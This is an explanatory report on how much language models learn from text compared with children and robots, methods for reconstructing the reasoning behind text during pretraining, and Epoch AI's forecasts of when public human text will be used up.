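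Newer models still differ from people on some tasks. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments, in which people list whatever properties come to mind for a concept, with 21 models. For abstract concepts, the models' lists differed greatly and consistently from people's, though their answers were closer to people's when they only had to give ratings. However, people blind from birth know a good deal about colour, which they must have learned largely from what others say. None of the experiments on models tests whether a model can apply what it knows, and one whose ratings for feet are poor could still give good advice on climbing a ladder.

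### Children need far fewer words

Children need far fewer words than language models do, as one might expect of learners with eyes and hands if text is a poor way to learn about the world. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month. The table compares his estimates with two training runs, converting tokens to words at 0.8 words per token.

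| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old, low estimate | 6 million |
| Five-year-old, high estimate | 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million |
| Chinchilla (1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.1 trillion |
| A model trained on 15 trillion tokens | 12 trillion |

Even a child who heard a million words a month would need a million years to hear 12 trillion. Frank suggests that children manage with so few words because evolution has prepared their brains, they learn through all their senses, and adults talk to them about what is going on around them. He adds that researchers usually give children easier tests than they give models, which exaggerates the difference.

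The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what a model can learn from a childlike amount of text. Its main track allows 100 million words, which The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares to what a child hears by age 13. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the 2025 round matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a grammar test. On elementary knowledge about the world, entries scored only a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The organisers also found that 100 million words were too few for models to learn reliably from examples in a prompt. Frank points out that children can learn a new board game from examples.

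The smaller track allows 10 million words, which is what a talkative household speaks in ten months. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the track's leaderboard as of 8 September 2026. An AI system, Qiushi Engine, produced the leading entry through a research programme it carried out autonomously. The top ten entries scored between 67 and 73 on grammar, where guessing gives 50, and between 36 and 41 on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5.

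A model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but very little physical common sense. Large models do have that common sense, and those trained only on text must have got it from the trillions of other words in their training data. This fits the idea that models need a great deal of text to learn about the physical world. It isn't proof, because BabyLM entries are also tiny, and their size could explain the gap. The organisers' own text models for 2025 had between about 31 and 120 million parameters.

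Adding images to the training data has not so far helped models in the BabyLM competition learn language better. Half the words in the standard corpus for the image track are captions, accompanied by 2.9 million images. No entry beat the organisers' own models in that track in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored well below them. The organisers' models did worse on language than the best models trained on text alone. Charpentier and colleagues suspect the cause is the competition's rules, under which entrants receive images already processed by a fixed vision model. Captions also take up room that conversation and stories would have filled.

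Video from a child's point of view has given better results. Researchers at New York University trained a model on about 60 hours of footage from a camera on one toddler's head and the words spoken nearby. Shown four pictures and a word, the model chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, as Science News' *How do babies learn words?* reports. Most of the words named everyday objects, such as "ball" and "crib". This is far from conversation, but it shows that a model can learn what some words refer to from a small amount of footage.

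### How much does a child see?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that children aren't short of data at all. By his reckoning, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 58 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres. If each fibre carries 10 bytes a second:

58 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

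Yann LeCun estimated the text used to train a large language model at about 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child in his comparison had taken in more than 50 times as much data. He later assumed one byte per second for each optic nerve fibre, which lowered the child's total to about 10^14 bytes. By then he was also counting more text per model, so the two totals were about equal.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. A very fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit after allowing for how predictable the text is. At that rate, four years of waking life come to 72 megabytes, about 16 million times less than LeCun's first figure.

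LeCun's petabyte overstates what a child learns from sight, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment earlier, and most of the rest is detail such as the exact pattern of a carpet. Zheng and Meister's figure is too low. It describes what people do, and a child can learn to recognise hundreds of faces without doing anything about them. The useful amount lies somewhere between 72 megabytes and a petabyte, a range too wide to support a conclusion about text. Children born blind receive none of LeCun's petabyte and still learn to talk and reason, though they do have touch and hearing.

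Even with an exact count, we couldn't tell how much of a child's advantage comes from the senses. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the child's brain, while a language model starts from random numbers. Children also choose much of what they experience. A toddler who repeatedly drops a spoon from a high chair is experimenting, whereas a model learning from text or recorded video can't decide what happens next.

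A classic experiment suggests that choosing one's own movements matters for learning. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked put out their paws as a surface approached and avoided an apparent drop. The passengers didn't; they had learned much less about how to use what they saw.

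### Recording actions for robots

People who build robots can't avoid the question of grounding, because a robot that can describe cups in detail may still drop one. A popular approach is to start with a model trained on text and images, then train it to imitate human operators using recordings of what a robot sensed and which motor commands the operator gave. Unlike text, such recordings weren't already being posted online for other reasons, so companies have to pay for nearly every hour of them.

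Reading 12 trillion words at 240 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 95,000 years. Collections of physical data cover far less time, though they have grown quickly. In 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over a year. In November 2025, another company, Generalist, reported 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects, or about 31 years.

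Video of people doing things is far more plentiful, but it doesn't include motor commands. Developers have several ways to fill them in. One is to estimate the position of the hand and fingers in each frame, then calculate how a robot's arm and gripper would have to move to follow the same path. Some developers also paint a robot arm over the human one, so that the images resemble what the robot's camera will record. Another way is to train a model to compare successive frames and produce a short code for whatever changed between them. A robot model can then be trained to predict these codes from large amounts of video, and it learns which motor commands go with which code from a smaller set of real robot recordings.

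In *EgoMimic* (2024), Simar Kareer and colleagues trained one model on both robot data and recordings from camera glasses worn by people doing tasks. For the tasks they tested, an extra hour of human recordings improved the robot more than an extra hour of robot data. Human recordings are also much quicker to make.

Video still leaves out how hard a person is pressing. Two clips of a hand holding an egg can look identical even if one grip is about to break it, and a video of a plasterer would show the stroke but not the pressure behind it. Some developers therefore have people do chores while holding a robot's gripper fitted with a camera, or while wearing gloves with pressure sensors.

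## Can a model reconstruct the thinking behind a text?

Sensors can record some of what text leaves out, such as how hard a hand presses, but not what a writer was thinking. A model has to infer the unwritten reasoning behind a text, which researchers call the latent thought, from the words themselves. Next-token prediction already encourages this to some extent, because knowing why someone is writing helps predict what they will write next.

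### Predicting can be harder than writing

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "1,873 times 2,909 is 5,448,557". The author worked it out on paper:

- 1,873 × 9 = 16,857
- 1,873 × 900 = 1,685,700
- 1,873 × 2,000 = 3,746,000
- Total: 5,448,557

A text may give the product of two large numbers without showing the working. A model training on "1,873 times 2,909 is" then has to assign probabilities to the digits of the answer without writing out any intermediate steps. It puts each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can't do more computation for a harder one.

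A rough estimate is enough to tell that the answer starts with 5.4 million, and it must end in 7 because 3 × 9 = 27. That leaves four digits, or 10,000 possibilities. A model that can only guess among them gets a total penalty of ln(10,000), or 9.2, while one that can multiply gets almost none.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, generalised from cases like this. He argued that predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it, so a model trained on human text can use abilities that the writers lacked, contrary to what people often assume. If each line of a list gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes, such as "8,633, 89, 97", the writer only had to multiply, but a predictor has to factorise. Scientists can copy their results from an instrument, whereas someone predicting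 the results section has to know how the experiment will turn out. Predicting a writer's mistakes is also harder than making them.

The argument is about what training rewards, which training may not achieve. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factorise the product of two very large primes, and Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT models to manage it. The reward can also be tiny. If one sentence like the multiplication example appeared in every million tokens, learning to multiply would lower the average loss by about 0.000009. Training might lower the loss more by using the same parameters for something common, or by memorising the products that people mention most.

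Critics made similar points in the discussion below *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One wrote that you can tell very little about what a system will do from what its loss function favours. Another saw no reason to think that a model of any realistic size could predict so well. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the claim that learning to imitate human text can't make a model smarter than the text. His argument does rebut that claim, but it doesn't show how much of an author's reasoning a model recovers through ordinary training. Several groups have tried to make models reconstruct that reasoning explicitly.

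### A formula with the thought in it

Statisticians call an unseen cause a latent variable. Treating the thought as one gives:

p(text) = Σ p(thought) × p(text | thought)

The sum runs over every thought that could have led to the text. In the umbrella example, rain and the forecast were equally likely, and the writer used "grabbed" nine times out of ten for rain and once in ten for the forecast. So:

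p("grabbed") = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Bayes' rule runs this backwards. Rain accounts for 0.45 of the 0.5, which is where the ideal reader's 90 per cent comes from.

Adding up every possible thought behind a text is impractical because a thought of 50 tokens, drawn from a list of 200,000, has about 10^265 possible versions. Practical methods sample a few instead. In some methods, the model writes a thought before it sees what comes next, and training reinforces the thoughts that help it predict. In others, a model reads the whole passage and writes down what might have led to it, and the developer adds the result to the corpus.

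### Thinking before the next word

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, to think before predicting. Their method has three steps:

1. Think: after every token of a web page, the model writes several short thoughts.
2. Talk: a small added network decides how far each thought should change the prediction of the next few tokens.
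3. Learn: if a thought led to better predictions than the average thought at the same place, training makes it more likely.

Training on maths-heavy web pages raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent, and its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1 and 42.6 per cent. All these scores are very low by current standards.

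On average, the thoughts hardly improved the model's predictions, because many tokens are easy to predict without them, such as the "ing" after "the person is run-". They helped mostly with hard tokens, such as the name of a theorem. In one example, a page explained that magnesium nitride can be "formed by heating the metal", and the thought that helped was a fragment about writing the equation for the reaction. Other useful thoughts were guesses at the next few words. These thoughts help with prediction, but they don't look much like what an author would have been thinking.

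*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. The model reasons at length and then makes a prediction, which earns 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. The paper trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the text of 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that a small model could predict easily. Accuracy on the hardest tokens rose to 23.8 per cent, from 20.4 per cent when the original model predicted them without reasoning first. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 68.9 to 71.1.

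When the original model had to reason before predicting, it got only 1.4 per cent of the hardest tokens right, so some of the training must have gone into learning how to do this odd task. In a sample of its reasoning after training, the model considers what textbooks usually put after a formula and how the page is formatted, as an editor might when guessing a missing word.

Dong and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to reason from the output of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, objected that this makes it unclear whether the method would help a base model. They started with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and used a graded reward:

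reward = ln p(next token | text so far, thought) − ln p(next token | text so far)

The second term comes from a slightly older copy of the model that predicts the token without a thought. If a thought raises the probability of the correct token from 0.05 to 0.2, the reward is ln(4), or about 1.39. A thought that lowers the probability gets a negative reward.

The model's average score on a set of maths and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. After both versions received the same further training, the lead fell from 5.2 points to 2.6. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tried a 12-billion-parameter model. Its average rose from 42.8 to 61.3, but its score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6 to 57.2. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a related method in which the model reasons before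 predicting a whole segment of text.

### Working backwards from the finished text

Explaining an answer is usually easier than finding it. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, cut maths web pages into chunks of about eight sentences. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini each chunk and the text before it, and asked for the background knowledge and reasoning that connected the two. They then continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the chunks together with these generated "thoughts". They placed the thought before its chunk at random half the time, to train the model to produce a thought and then the text, and after it the rest of the time, to train the model to infer thoughts from text.

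Every version trained on up to 8 billion tokens. In every run except the one with new pages, the original text totaled only 480 million tokens, which the model trained on repeatedly.

| Training text | MATH (competition problems), % | GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| New pages, no repetition | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the pages | 11.1 | 12.4 |
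| Its paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Pages with latent thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |
| Latent thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.4 | 20.2 |

Adding thoughts worked better than adding about 16 times as much real text. The last row helps to explain why. In that run, the thoughts no longer accompanied the chunks they explained, yet the model kept 85 per cent of its gain on MATH and about half of its gain on GSM8K. Ruan and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the gains come mainly from pairing thoughts with text, which fits GSM8K better than MATH. A lot of the benefit seems to have come just from reading GPT-4o-mini's explanations of maths. (This version also lacked the markers that set thoughts apart from text, so the missing pairs may not account for the whole drop.)

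Ruan and colleagues then tried to reduce their dependence on GPT-4o-mini. TinyLlama first learned to write thoughts from a starter set, in which GPT-4o-mini had supplied them for 240 million tokens of text. It then wrote four candidate thoughts for each chunk of a larger collection, and the program picked one at random, with odds in proportion to this weight:

weight = p(thought) × p(text | thought) / q(thought | text)

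The numerator is one term from the sum over thoughts. The denominator, q, is the probability that the model would write this thought after reading the text. The weight is therefore higher for thoughts that are simple and make the text likely, and it corrects for thoughts that the model writes too readily. If the model's guesses already followed Bayes' rule exactly, every thought would have the same weight, p(text), and choosing among them would have no advantage.

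A fresh copy of TinyLlama was trained on the chosen thoughts and generated new ones, and the cycle repeated. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and were well above those from the same amount of training on the original text alone. Scores on GSM8K fell in later rounds, but fine-tuning on similar problems removed the decline.

*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which two 8-billion-parameter models were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The first got ordinary maths and educational pages. The second got about a third as many pages, each followed by an analysis that another model, Qwen3-8B, had written as if it were an expert reading the page. Adding the analyses raised the score on GSM8K from 19.2 to 50.1, and on MMLU from 26.2, barely better than guessing, to 46.7. The second model averaged 43.9 over five tests,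 close to the 46.8 of Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on 150 times as many tokens. That comparison doesn't count the text Qwen3-8B was trained on. The analyses are also written from the point of view of a careful reader rather than the author, so they explain the text more than they reconstruct the thinking behind it.

Maths tests favour these methods because they reward written working. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) instead measured held-out loss on ordinary web text. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web pages and had Llama 3.1 8B write up to 32 additions for each page. Adding paraphrases lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, which they estimate would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting thoughts between parts of each page was equivalent to 1.80 times as much. Some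 of the extra benefit came because the model could train for about five times as many steps before it started to memorise its corpus and do worse on new text.

Even the run by Wang and colleagues used less than one per cent of the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3.1. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a teacher model again inserts thoughts into pretraining text, and reinforcement learning follows. *The Latent Space* (2026) surveys models that keep their intermediate thoughts as internal numbers instead of writing them out. One of these, Ouro, runs text through the same layers repeatedly and has up to 2.6 billion parameters. Leading developers publish little about their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them adds reconstructed thoughts to a full-sized corpus.

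### Whose thoughts are they?

A thought can make a text more probable without being the thought that produced it. Someone could also have worked out 1,873 × 2,909 as 1,873 × 3,000 minus 1,873 × 91, which is 5,619,000 − 170,443. The answer is the same either way, so the sentence doesn't show which method the author used.

Researchers generally ask for plausible thoughts and have no way to check whether the writer actually had them. *Recon* (2026), for example, shows a model a person's reply and asks for the inner monologue that led to it, written as if the reply did not exist yet. For *COIG-Writer* (2025), a collection of Chinese creative writing, human annotators reconstructed the reasoning behind finished articles. The checks covered whether the reasoning was coherent and justified the main creative choices. An invented account could pass these checks as easily as a true one.

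Nisbett and Wilson's participants also gave plausible reasons for their choices, many of them wrong. Given the answer "Tide", a model would probably suggest that the student's mother used it, not that the student had just memorised the word pair "ocean-moon". Reconstructions are also likely to be too tidy. The thoughts that GPT-4o-mini generated for Ruan and colleagues resemble textbook explanations, which leave out things like the three weeks a mathematician spent on an approach that failed. Inaccurate reconstructions hardly matter for learning to multiply, since any valid method gives the right answer, but they matter much more for learning how people make decisions or do research.

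Another objection is that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B learned from texts that include many worked solutions, so the thoughts they write for another model's corpus may repeat reasoning that other authors did show. The gains would then come from copying a teacher model trained on more text, and would be weak evidence of how much reasoning a model can recover from text that omits it.

The results of Wang and colleagues fit either explanation. In a related experiment, thoughts from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher worked better overall than those from a 7-billion-parameter one, so a stronger teacher doesn't always help more. But both teachers had themselves learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The experiment by Dong and colleagues has the same problem because of its starting model.

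Kim and colleagues offer indirect evidence against pure copying. When they made the student model five times larger and kept the same teacher, the added text helped it more. If the student gained only by catching up with the teacher, the text should have helped the larger model less. The later rounds of Ruan and colleagues' experiment are more direct evidence, because GPT-4o-mini supplied only the starter set. In a version with new text in each round, models did better with thoughts from the latest model than with thoughts from an earlier one. However, the process still began with GPT-4o-mini's examples of what a thought should look like.

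Zelikman et al. and Hatamizadeh et al. used no teacher and derived the reward from the text itself. Their results are the best evidence that a model can get more out of ordinary text by thinking about it. But their base models had already been trained on many worked solutions, and the experiments can't show whether the further training led the models to discover new reasoning or taught them to apply reasoning they had learned from those solutions.

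In a cleaner test, researchers would remove worked solutions from a corpus, train a model from scratch on the rest, and see whether it could still learn to produce useful thoughts. Training a capable model from scratch was too expensive for Kim and colleagues, so they used an existing model to write the thoughts. Testing whether the thoughts match the author's would be cheaper. Researchers could record people thinking aloud as they write, keep the transcripts out of the corpus, and compare them with a model's reconstructions.

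A model may benefit from text generated by a model that learned from the same data. For example, a model that can't multiply in one go may benefit from seeing the working. Kim and colleagues mention a common argument that the data processing inequality rules out any such benefit, but the theorem doesn't account for computation.

The inequality does rule out recovering a thought that left no trace in any text the model or its teacher learned from. If the woman with the umbrella wrote "took", which fits both reasons equally well, a thousand reconstructions could not show which reason was hers. If they all mentioned rain, because people usually give that reason, a model trained on them would become more confident about why she took the umbrella but would still be wrong half the time.

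## How much public human text exists, and when will it be used up?

Reconstructed reasoning still has to start from something a person wrote, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, have twice estimated when developers will use it up. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) redid the calculation under the same title and moved the date to about 2028.

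Both versions compare the amount of public text that people have written, which grows slowly, with the size of the largest training sets, which has grown very quickly. The forecast date is when the largest training set would be as big as the whole supply of public text.

### Counting the web

Nobody has a full list of web pages, so the 2024 version starts from Google's index, the set of pages that its search engine can return. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the index from the number of results Google reports for each of 100 words. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely by word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 per cent range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

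The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly picks a value for each input from its plausible range and combines them. The paper doesn't explain why the median is higher than 440 trillion, but the likely reason is that the input ranges are lopsided. The index could be almost five times as large as 250 billion pages but is unlikely to be less than two-fifths of that size. The midpoint of that range, measured by ratio, is about 350 billion pages. The number of bytes per token also varies, from about 2 to 5, depending on the text and the program that splits it. Using 2 instead of 4 would double the total, while using 5 would reduce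 it by only a fifth.

A separate estimate, which doesn't depend on Google, adds up the number of people online in each year since 1950 and multiplies the total by the amount that a user writes in a year. This gives 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach.

By this formula, everything people had posted by 2024 equals about 12 years of writing at the 2024 rate. The total implies that people write about 260 trillion tokens a year, or roughly 100 words a day for each of the world's five to six billion internet users. That seems high, given that the paper's own figures for Facebook, where the average user writes one post and five comments a month, come to about five words a day.

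The table lists these estimates alongside rougher ones for other sources. The Common Crawl figure is the same 7,000 bytes per page multiplied by the 75 billion distinct addresses in its collection.

| Source | Tokens (trillions) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | Number of pages |
| Google's index | 510 | Number of pages |
| Closed platforms, such as Facebook | 760 | Text on a few platforms, scaled up by their share of web traffic |
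| Messaging apps | More than 1,000 | 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps |
| The whole web | 3,100 | Number of internet users |
| Images | A few hundred | 30 tokens per picture |
| Video | About 1,000 | 30 tokens per second |

Some of these estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. Scaling up from Facebook gives 3,000 trillion tokens for the closed platforms, while scaling up from Reddit gives 140 trillion. The paper also makes arithmetic errors. It converts the words in a typical WhatsApp message to tokens by multiplying by 0.8 instead of dividing, so its estimate of 165 trillion tokens a year should be closer to 260 trillion. For video, it assumes a trillion seconds of new YouTube footage a year for ten years, which at 30 tokens per second is 300 trillion tokens, but it reports 100 trillion. Its total for all video should therefore also be about three times higher.

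The value of 30 tokens per picture is a rough compromise. One study estimated that an image contains about as much information as 3 tokens of text, while image models often use hundreds of tokens per image. This value doesn't affect the forecast, which uses only the text in Google's index.

### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is useless for training, including menus, spam and copies of other pages. In the 2024 version, Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can keep between 10 and 40 per cent of the text. They then allow for repetition, since a model can go through the same text several times and continue to improve, up to a point. They treat this as equivalent to having two to five times as much text. With values from the middle of both ranges:

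510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 330 trillion tokens

The published estimate of this effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The indexed web contains more than 300 trillion tokens, but only about 100 trillion of them are both unique and good enough to use. The rest of the effective stock is an allowance for training on those 100 trillion tokens more than once. People often misquote the 300 trillion figure as the amount of text on the internet.

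### Why the forecast moved

The 2022 version had a much smaller idea of what was good enough. Villalobos and colleagues looked at three well-known training sets of the time and found that about half of each came from the web. Most of the rest was books, scientific papers, code and news. They then estimated how much material of the scarcer kinds existed:

- Digitised books: 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words
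- Scientific papers: 0.6 to 1 trillion words
- Public code: 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words

They assumed that books, papers and code would always make up 30 to 50 per cent of a good training set, so the supply of these three determined how much web text they counted. This gave a total of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. Training sets were growing by more than 50 per cent a year, and they projected that demand would overtake this supply in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval ending in late 2025. If developers also used low-quality text, this would happen between 2030 and 2050.

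Two findings from 2023 changed the estimates. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections. Villalobos and colleagues say this raised their estimate of the stock of high-quality text about fivefold. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that models could train on the same text several times with little loss of performance. This is the basis for the allowance of two to five times for repetition.

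The 2022 forecast was right about demand but underestimated supply. In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. The forecast was based on an estimate that 9 trillion words of good text existed. Developers had not run out, because they had learned to find good text among ordinary web pages. The 2022 paper had listed this as a way it could be wrong, and better filters could raise the estimate again.

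### How quickly training sets grow

The 2024 version projects demand in two ways. One extends the past trend, in which the largest training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year (0.38 orders of magnitude). At that rate, they would grow from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in 3.4 years, reaching that size in autumn 2027.

The other starts from computing power and the Chinchilla rules of thumb: about 6 × N × D operations for N parameters and D tokens, and about 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing N with D/20 gives the amount of text a developer would want for a training run of C operations:

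C = 6 × D²/20, so D = √(20C/6)

Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training runs to reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP (arithmetic operations) in 2028. That is about a thousand times as much compute as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used. A run of this size would train a model with 20 trillion parameters on √(1.67 × 10^29), or about 400 trillion, tokens. This is somewhat more than the estimated stock of 300 trillion, but well within the uncertainty, and the stock would have grown a little by 2028. Combining the two projections gave a median of 2028 for the year the stock is used up, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

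Developers who overtrain need more text than this. With fivefold overtraining, or 100 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes D = √(100C/6), and the same compute requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. If compute grows fourfold each year, the demand for text doubles each year, so the date comes a little over a year earlier, in 2027. Hundredfold overtraining requires ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, or elevenfold overtraining.

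To see how far developers might overtrain their models, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that chooses its model size, amount of training text and price per token to maximise profit. The result depends on how strongly customers respond to quality and price. Under one set of assumptions, the usual 20 tokens per parameter is nearly optimal, while two others favour overtraining by fivefold and about a hundredfold. Nobody has good measurements of these customer responses, so the analysis mainly shows that heavy overtraining could be rational.

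### Which assumptions matter most

The date when the text runs out doesn't depend much on how much text there is, because demand grows so quickly. If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, doubling the stock delays the date by about ten months. The top of the 90 per cent interval for the stock is ten times the bottom, but the corresponding dates are only 2.6 years apart.

Several problems with the supply estimate have less effect than their size suggests on the projected date when the text will be used up. Villalobos and colleagues used result counts from Google's search interface for programmers, which are about twice as high as those on its ordinary web page for the same words. Using the lower counts would have halved the estimate. Search engines may also cover the non-Western web poorly. English pages make up about 45 per cent of Common Crawl, but one outside estimate puts English at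 only 20 per cent of the web. Correcting for that would raise the total by a factor of 2.25 at most and delay the projected date by about 11 months.

Google's index is also an odd measure of how much people write, because it has fluctuated for a decade without steady growth while the number of internet users has risen. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that old pages may be disappearing about as fast as new ones appear, since studies find that 2 to 16 per cent of links break each year. Google may also limit the size of its index and discard the pages it considers least useful. In either case, somebody may still hold copies of good text that the index no longer includes.

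The forecast assumes that the stock grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year, because there is no clear trend. The choice of rate hardly affects when the stock would be used up. Growth of 10 per cent a year for four years adds 46 per cent to the stock, and demand would catch up with that increase in about five months.

Quality is a harder problem because it has no agreed definition. The figure of 10 to 40 per cent reflects how much text developers can discard without lowering a model's scores on the tests they use, and some kinds of text improve those scores more than others. A long forum argument may not improve the scores but may still teach a model something about how people argue, so a developer who wanted a model to learn that might keep pages that others discard.

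The growth rate of demand matters far more than any of these. If it were half as high, at 0.19 orders of magnitude a year, going from Llama 3 to 300 trillion tokens would take almost seven years instead of 3.4. But Epoch AI now estimates that language datasets grow 3.7 times a year, based on models going back to 2010. If the largest datasets had grown at that rate since Llama 3, one would have reached 300 trillion tokens in summer 2026.

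### Training sets since 2024

Developers' own figures allow a partial check. Epoch AI's list of training sets includes Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both from April 2025, and Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot, gives a training set of 15.5 trillion tokens. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot continued training the same model on about 15 trillion more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger of which was trained on 33 trillion. The reports on three other models from the summer of 2026 give smaller amounts: 12.5 trillion in *Motif 3* (2026), about 12 trillion in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and 8.2 trillion in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

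The last column below shows how large the biggest training set would have been if it had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since Llama 3.

| Model | Date | Tokens (trillions) | Trend (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 | 22 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 37 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 44 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | 47 |
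| Kimi K2.5 (including K2) | January 2026 | about 30 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | 100 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 112 |

The forecast was accurate for a year. Qwen3 was almost exactly on the trend, but none of the later models in the table used as much text as Qwen3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only a third of what the trend implied. If the largest training sets resumed growing by a factor of 2.4 a year at the end of 2026, starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in about May 2029.

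The table can't show whether demand has levelled off, because it includes only developers who publish the number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish it for their leading models, and they have far more compute than most of the developers listed. Developers can also stop disclosing this information. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot did not disclose the training data when it launched the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026.

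Epoch AI's list contains one much larger number, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI never published that figure, and Epoch seems to have inferred it from training compute. The model uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token, and dividing the listed training compute by six times that number gives 160 trillion tokens. The list gives only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss model released the same day. If some of the compute went into reinforcement learning, 150 trillion is too high for pretraining text.

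A company with more chips could use up the stock of text sooner than the forecast predicts if it trained models the way DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. That model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. Training it on 33 trillion tokens therefore took about 10^25 operations. For that much compute, the formula behind the forecast gives only about 6 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek used almost six times as much text as the forecast would have predicted. Because the amount of text rises with the square root of compute, a company with a hundred times DeepSeek's compute that kept the same proportions would want ten times as much text, or 330 trillion tokens, more than the entire effective stock.

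The published totals also count more than unique human text. Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5 both trained on images as well as words. The 12 trillion tokens for Solar Open 2 include a trillion that its developer selected from the same corpus for another pass, and the total for A.X K2 includes text written by other models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an unusually open corpus in which web and question-and-answer text makes up 5.3 of about 21.6 terabytes, and much of the rest is worked reasoning and rewritten text. Token size also varies between models. On public code, GPT-4's tokenizer averages 3.8 characters per token and Mixtral's averages 2.9, so the same code is about 30 per cent more tokens for Mixtral.

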